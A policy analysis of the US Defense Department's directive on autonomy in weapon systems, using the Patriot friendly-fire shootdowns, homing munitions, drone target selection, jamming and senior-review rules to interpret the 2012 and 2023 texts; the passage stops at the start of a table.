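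The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. US Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

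Public accounts leave the battery's mode unclear. The British summary describes a crew that decided to fire, which fits semi-automatic mode, whereas Hawley implies that Patriot units were already using automatic mode. If the crew authorized the shot, the accident also counts against the assumption that a human decision makes this kind of weapon safe, because the crew's information came from the same system that had made the mistake.

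After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launcher fired. They put the launchers on standby and left the system in automatic mode, so that it could not engage until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command center, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley writes that the tactical director there ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The director had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

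Hawley has given two accounts of the classification error. In his 2007 report, the jet was misclassified as a ballistic missile. In his 2017 account, radar interference created a false track and there was no missile. The system fired at the false track, and the interceptor, which carries its own seeker, searched for the missile and found the F/A-18 nearby. In that account, the system had not mistaken the jet for a missile before it fired.

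An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this judgment hindsight, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army's operational tests had already revealed problems with how Patriot classified targets. According to his 2007 report, the Army neither fully fixed these problems in the software nor taught operators about them.

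The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, or thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile.

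The two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, though they amounted to only about one for every 20,000 sorties. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even rare classification errors can account for a large share of engagements. The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol, which would make sense under heavy missile attack, was poorly suited to these conditions, and it recommended more operator control.

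The two readings of "materiel" would have led to the same result here. Even if the exemption covered only incoming munitions, a Patriot intended to shoot down ballistic and anti-radiation missiles could meet the limit on targets. The narrower reading would keep the department from building exempt weapons to shoot at crewed aircraft, but an exempt weapon could still misclassify a crewed aircraft as a missile.

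### What still protects the people nearby

An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's general requirement to reduce "unintended engagements". The Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns would both count as unintended engagements, because no commander meant to attack either aircraft. The deaths of an enemy helicopter crew would not count if the commander intended the gun to shoot down attacking helicopters. Harm to civilians near the base counts only if it is "unacceptable", meaning beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

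The 2012 version defines an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not mean to target. The 2023 version drops the reference to damage and covers force "against" them. The change matters for near misses. In December 2024, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The first missile hit one jet, whose crew ejected, and the second missed the other. The miss would be an unintended engagement under the 2023 wording, but not clearly under the 2012 wording.

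The 2023 glossary is also more explicit about risk. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never firing. This standard is reasonable for missile defense, since holding fire can also kill people, but it leaves the department to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

Proportionality, a rule of the law of war, forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage. The base gun cannot make this judgment for each shot, so the commander has to make it before switching on automatic mode, taking into account where stray rounds and debris will land. A child in the cab of the attacking truck would count as a civilian, but the gun may be unable to detect the child. The rule does not protect the crew of an enemy helicopter, who are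 combatants. It does not protect friendly aircrews either, so their safety depends on correct identification.

Exempt weapons are not subject to one check designed to protect bystanders. Under the 2023 version of the directive, senior reviewers must verify before formal development that a weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets".

Exempt weapons must still go through the directive's tests, which include analysis of unexpected behavior. The 2023 version also requires monitoring to detect when a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for more testing. An example would be a Patriot unit that expected a missile barrage but then operated in skies full of friendly aircraft. However, Scharre points out that testing and training must now "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons work as expected, whereas the 2012 version required them to "ensure" it. Human Rights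 Watch warned in 2013 that fights between machines are inherently unpredictable and could harm civilians even when the weapons attack only materiel. Tests also help only if someone acts on the results, which the Army had not fully done with Patriot.

The last protection is the operator's ability to stop the weapon. The 2023 version strengthens this a little by adding that controls can be made understandable "by clearly indicating" which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. Confusion about this was central to the F/A-18 accident, in which the tactical director did not realize that readying a launcher would fire it.

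Even with better controls, operators have trouble staying attentive. An Army general told Hawley's laboratory that the Patriot operator's job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated weapon in those conditions, and argues that with a poorly trained crew the weapon becomes "a de facto fully automated system". The Army has since taught operators to question the system's classifications, but as of 2017 it had not made their training much longer.

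Even when a person decides to fire, others may not be able to correct the decision in time. The investigation into the *Gettysburg* shootdown blamed people, not an automatic mode. It found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that the captain's team could not help. The cruiser fired at both jets within about a minute, and calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*.

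## What an operator must select before a semi-autonomous weapon engages

The limit to materiel targets applies only to weapons that select their own targets. If an operator selects the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous, and the Department of Defense can build and field it without senior review, even to kill people. Paragraph 4.c.(1) of the 2012 version lets semi-autonomous weapons apply lethal force and does not limit what they attack. Paragraph 1.2.d.(1) of the 2023 version does the same for those with no autonomous mode.

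Within a week of the first version's release, the physicist Mark Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, summarized the policy as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men." The slogan fits the exemptions well, though Gubrud added that senior officials could still approve a machine that targets people. But it does not specify how much a machine may do while "men target men", which depends on what counts as selecting a target.

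### The tasks software may perform

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lists tasks that software may take over. Suppose an armed drone's software detects five people, tracks them, identifies one as a machine gunner and marks all five on the operator's screen. The operator taps two of them. The software works out which to attack first, waits for a clear shot and guides a missile to each. The drone is semi-autonomous throughout, because the Department of Defense requires only that the operator keep control over "the decision to select individual targets and specific target groups".

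The list of tasks is not exhaustive, so the software could presumably also rank the five people before the operator sees them, or display only the two with the highest scores. In the second case, the operator would still make the selection but would not know who had been left out.

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, who was Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, distinguishes the classes by the order of selection and activation. A person selects a semi-autonomous weapon's target and then activates the weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it. This distinction works for missiles but less well for the drone over the tree line, which was already active when its operator selected the target. The directive's definition requires only that selection come before the attack,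 whether or not the weapon is already active.

The definition clearly distinguishes approving an attack from failing to stop one. If the drone proposes a person as a target and attacks only when the operator presses a button, it is semi-autonomous. If it attacks after ten seconds unless the operator presses a button to stop it, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it needs senior review because its target is a person. The operator may look at the same picture for the same ten seconds in both cases, but if the operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing, only the second drone attacks. That seems a good reason to treat the two designs differently.

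In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Gubrud (2015) called weapons that need only a human "Go" nearly autonomous, because engineers could easily modify them not to need it. He also argued that "Human control is not meaningful if operators just approve machine decisions". Under the directive, the modified weapon would count as a new autonomous weapon and go to senior review, but there is no comparable safeguard against an operator who approves everything.

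### "Determination" and "identification"

Target selection changed from a "determination" in the 2012 version to an "identification" in the 2023 version, and the Department of Defense has not explained why. Scharre's commentary covers only the changes he thought most significant and does not discuss this one. He considered the substance of the semi-autonomous definition unchanged.

A determination is a decision, but an identification may only mean recognizing something. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may perform tasks that include "identifying potential targets", so since 2023 the directive has used nearly the same word for something a machine may do and for what an operator must do.

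The change could matter most when software proposes a person as a target and an operator agrees. For example, software analyzing drone video might mark a man on a roof as an artillery spotter and recommend an attack, which the operator approves five seconds later. Under the 2012 wording, the operator selected the man, because the approval determined that the drone would attack him. Under the 2023 wording, someone could argue that the software had already identified him for engagement and that the operator only approved its choice. On that reading, the drone would not be semi-autonomous, and the new wording would be stricter than the old.

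Someone could also use the new wording to argue for a looser rule. If selecting a target only means identifying it, perhaps an operator selects the man just by confirming that the figure on the screen is the one in the recommendation, without separately deciding whether to attack him.

Neither argument is very convincing. The 2023 definition refers to identification "for engagement", and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires the operator to control a decision. Until the operator approves the attack, the man on the roof is only a potential target, and software may cue potential targets to operators. Under both versions, therefore, the drone is semi-autonomous and five seconds of attention is enough.

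The wording matters more for interpreting official assurances. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine, the services' shared guidance on choosing and attacking targets. The department approved the revision in April but did not publish it. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, a French-language summary of Bloomberg's report, describes a shift from procedures in which a human operator initiates every action to ones in which AI could start some steps under human supervision. A defense official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets. This assurance is clear if "select" means deciding to attack, but harder to interpret if it means identifying targets, because many of these tools are designed to help do that.

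The summary doesn't specify which steps AI could start. The doctrine is compatible with the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon if AI starts only steps such as searching for targets or nominating them. If AI can also start the attack itself, the weapon that carries it out is autonomous. The 2023 version of the directive requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to write joint doctrine that follows it, so a change in doctrine cannot change whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous.

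### Specific target groups

Both versions of the directive let an operator select either individual targets or a "specific target group". If the operator selects a group, a semi-autonomous weapon may choose among the group's members.

Work's example is the CBU-105, a bomb that the US military used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It steers itself over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads called skeets, which can cover an area of 1,500 by 500 feet. Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armored vehicle. The aircrew selects the group, but nobody selects which vehicle each skeet will hit. Work points out that putting a person in control of every attack would take 40 operators for one bomb, because only seconds pass between release and impact.

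The directive expressly allows an operator to select groups of targets, as Work points out in reply to some readers who have concluded that such a weapon breaks the department's policy because no operator selects the individual vehicles. But the 2012 version did not define a specific target group, so an official could have argued that all the enemy tanks in a valley, or in a province, were one.

The 2023 version defines a "specific target group" as "a discrete group of potential targets" and excludes general classes and specific types of target, such as a particular model of tank. Scharre writes that the term had caused considerable confusion when it was undefined. He considers the definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 version because it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is.

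The definition's examples, such as a formation of tanks, are all military equipment, but the definition refers to "potential targets" without excluding people. Since semi-autonomous weapons may attack people, a group of people can probably be a specific target group too. Three instructions that an operator might give an armed drone illustrate how the definition applies to such a group.

In the simplest case, the operator sends a drone to attack one named person. That person is an individual target, so the drone is semi-autonomous. This is straightforward if the operator can see the person on video and lock the drone onto them. But the operator might instead load a photograph and send the drone to look for a matching face in a town. This still seems to meet the definition, because the operator has selected an individual and the department intends the drone to attack nobody else. However, the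 software now has to identify that person, perhaps in a crowded market. If it picks the wrong person, the directive would treat the death as an unintended engagement, and the mistake would not by itself make the drone autonomous. This drone arguably relies more on machine judgment than a sentry gun that fires at anyone who climbs a fence, but only the sentry gun needs senior review.

The operator might instead select eight people seen in a trench. They are a discrete group in one place, much like a formation of tanks, and the drone could attack them in any order without asking again. A ninth person who crawls into the trench a minute later is not part of the group. Software that recognizes only "people in this trench" would have no way to tell, and the ninth person might be a medic. (One of the original eight might also surrender, which raises a separate legal problem.)

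An instruction to attack anyone carrying a rifle inside a marked area would fail the test. "Anyone carrying a rifle" is a general class, and limiting it to an area doesn't make it a discrete group, because its members depend on who walks in. A drone built to follow this instruction would be autonomous and would need senior review. Noah Tan similarly wrote in Just Security that the examples in the 2023 definition suggest "any hostile soldier" is too broad. He also complained that the department has never made clear how tightly bound a group has to be.

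One plausible test is whether the group's membership was already fixed when the operator selected it. A group of riflemen the operator can see in a courtyard would pass, but a group defined as anyone who carries a rifle through that courtyard in the next hour would not. The directive doesn't state this test, but the test fits the examples, since a formation of tanks has a definite set of members at any given moment.

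### Munitions that lock on after launch

Some missiles cannot detect their target when they leave the launcher. To sink a ship beyond the horizon, a crew works out where the ship will be when the missile arrives and fires at that location. When the missile gets close, its seeker (the sensor in its nose) switches on, and the missile homes in on a ship within the seeker's view without an operator confirming that it is the right one.

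The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes these munitions only if they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the only targets in view when the seeker switches on are those an operator selected. A crew might do this by using a recent position for the target, checking for other ships nearby and keeping the seeker off until the missile is close. Neither version of the directive gives a minimum probability, so the wording would arguably still cover a missile fired into a busy shipping lane, where even the best available procedures may leave a fair chance of hitting the wrong ship.

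Weapons like this are much older than the directive. The US Navy's Fido torpedo, which entered combat in May 1943, steered toward the noise of German submarines. If the definition had left out such homing munitions, the department would have had to treat ordinary, decades-old designs as autonomous weapons.

But a missile that looks at one patch of sea differs little from one that searches for a target, which Work classes as autonomous. His example is the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s. A crew fired it toward an enemy ship's estimated position, and if the missile found nothing there, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. After half an hour, a ship capable of 30 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. The crew had a particular ship in mind, but by the end of the search the missile might attack any ship that resembled it. The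 directive does not specify how large an area a seeker can cover before homing on a selected target becomes searching for a new one.

The same clause could cover a munition used against people. It might fly to a trench where an operator had seen eight soldiers, switch on a camera and dive at a human shape. In an otherwise empty stretch of no-man's-land, good procedures could make it very likely that only those eight would be in view. In a village, the munition would probably find other people first, and it is hard to see what procedure would prevent that.

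### The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile

The best-known dispute about operator selection concerns the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed with the Navy to attack enemy warships from beyond the reach of their defenses. On its program page, *LRASM*, DARPA calls the missile "semi-autonomous" and says it should depend less on network links and other platforms and be better at telling targets apart.

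A 2013 test off the California coast cast doubt on that label. *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014), a New York Times report, says that a B-1 bomber launched the missile and the bomber's pilots directed it at first. Halfway to its destination, the missile cut off communication. It then "decided which of three ships to attack" and struck a 260-foot freighter with nobody on board.

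At a DARPA event that December, Gubrud asked officials whether the missile was an autonomous weapon, which would have required senior review. They didn't answer. Markoff later got confirmation that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud also described a promotional video by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in which the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, picks out one ship among several and plans its final approach, all without contact with a person. He wondered what a missile would have to do before the Pentagon called it fully autonomous.

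Gubrud argued that an operator's selection may be only an idea of a target, leaving the missile to decide which real object matches it. The missile receives radar echoes and infrared light, which weather and enemy countermeasures can distort. Its software compares them with stored data and produces a score, and the missile attacks if the score is high enough. The threshold has to be below certainty, or the missile would never attack. Gubrud concluded that such a weapon makes a fatal decision even when it does what its operator wanted, and he wrote that hitting the intended ship shows only that it has not malfunctioned yet. He proposed calling any weapon autonomous once it operates without further human intervention.

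Gubrud recounts a series of exchanges in which Scharre and Horowitz disagreed with him. They wanted to reserve the word "decision" for humans, because applying it to weapons raises murky questions about machine intelligence and free will. They suggested defining semi-autonomous weapons by whether "a human has decided" that the targets are to be engaged. In a 2015 commentary for the think tank CNAS, Scharre made the related point that how intelligent a machine is differs from which tasks a person has handed over to it. He compared weapons to a self-driving car, which may change lanes and even choose the route, though a person presumably chooses the destination.

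They also pointed to the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed in on the noise of ships' propellers. If torpedoes like that count as autonomous, they argued, "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud answered that the concern is about future weapons and that a treaty could exempt old ones.

Scharre and Horowitz describe the directive more accurately. It classifies weapons by the operator's decision, so a missile that finds the one ship its crew selected is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its software. Markoff's description of the test is compatible with that classification. The crew may have selected the freighter in advance, leaving the missile to distinguish it from the other two ships, or selected all three as a group, leaving the missile to choose among them. The semi-autonomous label would be wrong under the 2023 definition only if the crew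 had programmed the missile to sink any ship of a certain type. Under the 2012 definition, the label was debatable even in that case, because the text did not rule out selecting a type of target.

Gubrud is right that the directive puts almost no limit on what a semi-autonomous weapon can do, as long as a human selects its targets. He asked whether an operator could select them by name, type, location, description or behavior, which the 2012 version didn't specify. The 2023 version answers part of the question by ruling out selection by type or general class. It doesn't limit how far a weapon may travel to find a selected target, how long it may search or how certain a match must be.

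These omissions matter less for ships than for people. A warship is large, there are few others like it, and navies track them closely. An equivalent missile built to hunt a selected person would have to distinguish that person from thousands of others of roughly the same size and shape, many of them civilians.

### What the operator must know, and for how long it stays true

An operator can make a clear selection based on poor information. The directive addresses this mainly through its rules on operators' controls and displays, which are meant to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets. The controls must show how to switch functions on and off and give feedback on "system status", all of which is information about the weapon. Neither version requires that the operator see the target, have live video of it or know why the software proposed it. The 2023 version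 requires technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those personnel need not include the operator.

Other writers have proposed more than the operator-selection rule requires. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, concluded that operators should make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that an attack is lawful. Work's 2021 principles are similar and specifically mention whether there are noncombatants in the area. Gubrud went further, proposing an encrypted record of each human decision and the data behind it for others to check later. The rule requires no such record and doesn't list what an operator has to know.

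The directive also sets no minimum time for deliberation, which has become more important as software proposes targets faster. The Maven Smart System, an AI platform that the US military uses to find and manage targets, could once process about 1,000 targets a day and can now process 5,000 with large language models, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026). She also said that the ability to check what lies behind commanders' decisions is eroding. If 20 people were on duty at all times and divided 5,000 targets a day among them, they could spend just under six minutes on each. That may be plenty of time for a radar site that has not moved in a year, but it is much less adequate for deciding whether someone carrying a long object across a field is a soldier or a farmer.

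Processing a target does not mean attacking it, and many of these targets may never reach a weapon's operator. Military leaders also insist that people remain in charge. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI could turn work that took hours or days into seconds. *Beyond Targeting*, a study of military AI by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), opens with this statement. Even if both of Cooper's claims are true, the directive has no rule to stop the final decision from shrinking to seconds as well. Six months after Cooper's statement, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

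The directive may not cover software like Maven. The 2023 version excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly enough to include related equipment and services, so software that sends targets directly to a drone is arguably part of the drone's weapon system. The argument is weaker for a planning tool at a distant headquarters. If such a tool is excluded, the directive's testing rules apply to the weapon that attacks but not to the software that first flagged the person.

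The directive also sets no limit on how much time may pass between selecting a target and attacking it. In Just Security, Tan gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation, which a reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. The formation was a specific target group when the brigade selected it, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. Tan is unsure whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one, and thinks that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment. He is also unsure whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if the drones then violated the law of war.

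The directive probably does not allow the swarm to continue as a semi-autonomous weapon. Unless the drones can recognize those particular tanks, they can only look for tanks of the same model, and the 2023 definition excludes a model of tank as a target group. The brigade's best counterargument would rely on the clause about munitions that lock on after launch. If reconnaissance showed no other tanks for miles, any tank the drones found would almost certainly belong to the formation.

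That counterargument would rarely hold for the eight soldiers in the trench. In 20 minutes they could be in a village among people who look much like them, or other soldiers could have taken their place. The 2023 version requires a weapon to keep to the time and area its operator intended, which would reduce the risk of hitting the wrong people if the operator intended the attack to last two minutes. But the operator could also intend it to last an hour, and the directive does not specify when that is too long.

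## Lost communications and weapons with an autonomous mode

An operator who selects targets over a radio link cannot do so when an enemy jams the link. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this link the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, because most of them drift off course or crash without it. One remedy is to let a drone choose its own targets when it cannot reach its operator. The 2012 version of the directive had a rule about this, but the 2023 version does not.

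### The 2012 rule

Paragraph 4.c.(1) of the original Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, covered semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as drones and robot boats. They had to be designed so that a weapon with degraded or lost communications "does not autonomously select and engage" any target that "an authorized human operator" had not already selected. This requirement remained after the administrative change of 2017.

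The rule applied to both people and equipment, and it let a weapon finish attacking a target that an operator had selected before the link failed. Senior reviewers could also have approved a drone that found and attacked targets by itself once it was jammed, so the rule was not a ban.

The rule partly duplicated the definitions, under which a drone that picks its own targets whenever its link fails is already an autonomous weapon, even if an operator picks its targets the rest of the time. But the rule also made designers decide in advance what the weapon would do when jammed, and the word "authorized" ruled out targets selected by an enemy who had hijacked the link.

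### What replaced it

Under paragraph 1.2.d.(1) of the directive's 2023 version, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Degraded communications now appear only in the glossary, in a list of things that can cause a weapon to fail.

Scharre comments on the new condition but not on the missing sentence, perhaps because he thought the omission made little difference. Human Rights Watch (2023) did not include the omission in its list of problematic revisions either. It did object to the deletion of a phrase about losing "control" of a weapon to unauthorized parties. An unnamed official replied that the word "control" had raised questions about how control differs from judgment.

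Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, has discussed jamming but not this sentence. At an event in January 2024, Allen told him that when someone jams a remotely piloted weapon, "either the asset is useless or it's autonomous", and Horowitz answered "Exactly", according to CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). In 2025 he wrote that the war in Ukraine had shown why militaries need AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones.

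The drafters seem to have dropped the rule because they thought the new condition made it unnecessary. These remarks might suggest that the department wanted to make room for drones that keep fighting when jammed, but dropping the rule would have been a poor way to do that, because the 2023 text does not exempt such drones from senior review.

They were right about weapons deliberately designed to choose targets, and for those weapons the new condition is broader. It covers weapons on both crewed and uncrewed platforms, and it applies whatever causes the weapon to start choosing targets for itself.

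Accidents are a different matter, because the new condition depends on what the department intends. Suppose a software flaw makes a drone treat the last person it was tracking as a selected target whenever the link drops. Under the 2012 version, that design broke the rule even if nobody intended it. Under the 2023 version, the drone arguably keeps its exemption, because none of its modes is intended to be autonomous. Testers should catch the flaw, since they must check that weapons work against "realistic and practicable countermeasures", which presumably include jamming. But that general testing duty is less specific than the 2012 rule about lost links.

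### A drone that loses its link

Suppose an armed drone is looking for a mortar team near a village when jamming cuts it off from its operator.

If the operator has already selected two men loading a mortar, both versions of the directive let the drone attack them after it loses contact. Allen overlooks this ordinary possibility in presenting a choice between a useless drone and an autonomous one. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that can circle before it attacks, could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight paths without a signal. But without a connection, the operator can't call off the attack if a child walks up to the mortar.

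Both versions also require a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended to end it or turn to the operator. The 2012 version judged this only by time and required the weapon to "seek" further input. The 2023 version adds geographic area and other constraints, and requires the weapon to "obtain" the input before continuing. A jammed drone can't obtain input even if it seeks it, so under the 2023 wording it has to break off such an engagement. If the two men drive out of the area the operator intended, the drone must therefore end the attack. If they stay where they are, the rule stops the attack only if something else has taken it outside the operator's intentions, which the drone may be unable to detect.

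If communications are lost before the operator has selected anyone, the 2012 rule plainly forbids the drone to pick a target itself. It can keep tracking people, fly home or crash. The 2023 version leads to the same result less directly. A drone meant to pick a target after losing communications has an autonomous mode, and because its targets are people, it needs senior review. The duty to stop or obtain input adds little, since the drone has not begun an engagement it could stop.

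The versions differ most for a drone whose autonomous mode is switched off. The 2012 version did not mention weapons with two modes. If the autonomous mode stayed off when the link was lost, the drone satisfied the lost-communications rule, and a program office that intended only semi-autonomous use could argue that the drone was exempt. If losing the link turned the mode on, the drone needed senior review. Under the 2023 version, the drone needs review because it has the mode, even if the mode would stay off throughout the jamming.

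### Weapons with both modes

Paragraph 1.2.c of the 2023 version expressly includes weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation" among those that need senior approval. The directive gives no reason, but the jammed drone suggests one. Once the autonomous mode is installed, changing a single setting lets a drone that would have waited for its operator find and attack people on its own. Operators will be most tempted to change that setting when jamming has made the other mode useless, so how well the autonomous mode works should be known before then.

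An automatic mode that only defends a ship against missiles and aircraft, like the Phalanx's, can fit the exemption for defensive weapons. Scharre, who gives Aegis and Patriot as examples of weapons with several modes, writes that a weapon with an autonomous mode must be reviewed, which is too broad if taken literally.

The directive's exemptions do not clearly cover a gun that shoots down drones automatically but fires at people only when an operator selects them. The gun has an autonomous mode, so it does not fit the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. The defensive exemption covers weapons that select materiel, but has no provision for the same weapon's use against people whom an operator selects. The sensible solution is to judge each mode separately, because otherwise adding an exempt anti-drone mode to an ordinary remotely operated gun would subject the whole gun to senior review.

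It is also somewhat unclear whether a weapon needs senior review if the department buys it with an autonomous mode but promises not to use that mode. One question in the directive's flow chart is whether a weapon is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". A program manager who planned to leave the mortar-hunting drone's autonomous mode off could answer yes and skip the review. Paragraph 1.2.d.(1) suggests that the drone does need review, because it has a mode intended to work autonomously. The manager could reply that nobody intends the drone to function in that mode. But then the paragraph's words about modes would add almost nothing, and Scharre understands them to mean that having the mode is enough to require review.

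### Supervised weapons that lose their supervisor

The 2012 rule on lost communications never applied to operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select their own targets even when the link works. Lost communications have become a more pressing issue for these weapons since the 2023 version exempted those that defend uncrewed ships and vehicles, where the supervisor may be hundreds of miles away.

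Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) assumes that a networked weapon may still fire after losing contact with its operator, but the directive's definitions make this less certain. An operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can stop it "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists communications degradation as a cause of failure. On a strict reading, a weapon that keeps firing after jamming cuts off its operator does not meet the definition and so was never exempt.

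A designer could satisfy the strict reading by making the weapon hold fire whenever the link fails. An enemy could then stop an uncrewed ship from defending itself by jamming its link before launching a missile. That would defeat the purpose of the exemption, and the directive does not resolve the problem.

### Weapons held back by doctrine

Noah Tan wrote in Just Security in 2026 that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but that militaries field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". If so, an order could change what these weapons do without any change to their hardware or software.

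Tan's examples only partly support the claim. Anduril has marketed its Altius 600 and 700 drones as having an operator "on the loop", although operators reportedly still approve each engagement. Tan attributes this to "system design and standard operating procedure", so doctrine may not be the only reason. The Switchblade 600 can follow a selected target without a link, but a semi-autonomous weapon could do that too. The Turkish Kargu-2 fits the claim more closely, because its manufacturer says that a human operator fully performs its precision strikes, but the evidence that it can operate without one comes largely from the disputed reports about Libya.

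The distinction between design and doctrine affects whether an American weapon needs senior review. If a drone's software prevents it from firing without an operator's approval, the drone has no autonomous mode and is exempt. If the software can carry out an attack without approval and only a manual requires the operator to approve it, the drone still has an autonomous mode. Scharre reads the 2023 version as requiring senior review for the second drone unless its autonomous mode fits another exemption.

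The Small Wars Journal (2026) reported a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones in a Ukrainian test cut their own communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without a human making the final decision. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and officially it does not field weapons that can do this.

An American swarm that worked in the same way would be autonomous under both versions of the directive, even if its link were cut on purpose, because no operator would have selected its targets. The US military could test such a swarm on a range without senior review, since review begins only when a weapon is about to enter formal development. That allowance would not extend to combat, because the 2023 glossary separates experiments from "operational use", and killing enemy soldiers would almost certainly count as operational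 use.

### Software updates

A manufacturer can also leave the autonomous mode out and add it later. The mortar-hunting drone could enter service as a semi-autonomous weapon without senior review. Like the modified counter-drone gun, it would need that review once an update let it choose human targets on its own. The 2023 version expressly requires review for such modifications to non-autonomous weapons, a requirement the 2012 version did not spell out in its policy section.

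An autonomous weapon that has already passed senior review needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon and the differences take it outside the approval. Each version is compared with the approved weapon rather than with the previous version, so a series of small updates can add up to a substantial change, and someone has to track their combined effect.

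Updates that leave the decision with the operator do not trigger senior review, even if they change which people the operator sees. For example, new software might make the drone much more likely to mark a man carrying a pipe as a man carrying a mortar tube. The drone would still have to go through further testing, and the 2023 version of the directive requires a legal review of modifications to semi-autonomous weapons, which the 2012 version did not expressly mention.

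The Congressional Research Service says that testing is required whenever a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The 2023 text is slightly looser than the 2012 version, which required testing of each new operating state. It now calls for "appropriate and tailored" testing as the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation directs. Scharre thinks the added flexibility in test methods is important because the technology moves so fast.

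The 2023 version also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms with new data. This is sensible because a drone that misidentifies people needs fixing quickly, but software that is easy to correct may also be easy to make more autonomous. The bomber-hunting drones that Horowitz imagines would gain their autonomy through updated software, which would first have to pass rigorous testing.

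## What senior review asks of a weapon that selects people

The Army's hypothetical sentry gun, which shoots people approaching a base while a guard watches, fits none of the exemptions. Under the 2023 version of the directive, it must pass senior review before formal development and again before fielding. War on the Rocks, a national security website, describes these as "two extra rounds of review" on top of the usual checks.

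Under the Department of Defense's 2023 version of the directive, the military departments, including the Army, must submit their own weapons for review when approval is required, as must Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. They may support only weapons that are technically feasible, lawful and consistent with the directive, so the Army should drop a design that fails any of these conditions before it reaches the reviewers.

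Each round has three reviewers, and two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, take part in both. All three must approve, so any one of them can block the gun.

The directive requires both rounds of review for a weapon "to be developed and then fielded by DoD". This suggests that a weapon the department buys ready-made, such as a sentry gun that a company designed at its own expense, needs only the second round, before fielding.

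### What the reviewers must verify

Allen, writing for CSIS, counted 11 requirements for senior review in the 2012 version. The 2023 version has 14, seven for each round of review. Two of the three additions concern AI, and the third concerns risks to people and things that are not targets. The table groups the 14 by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
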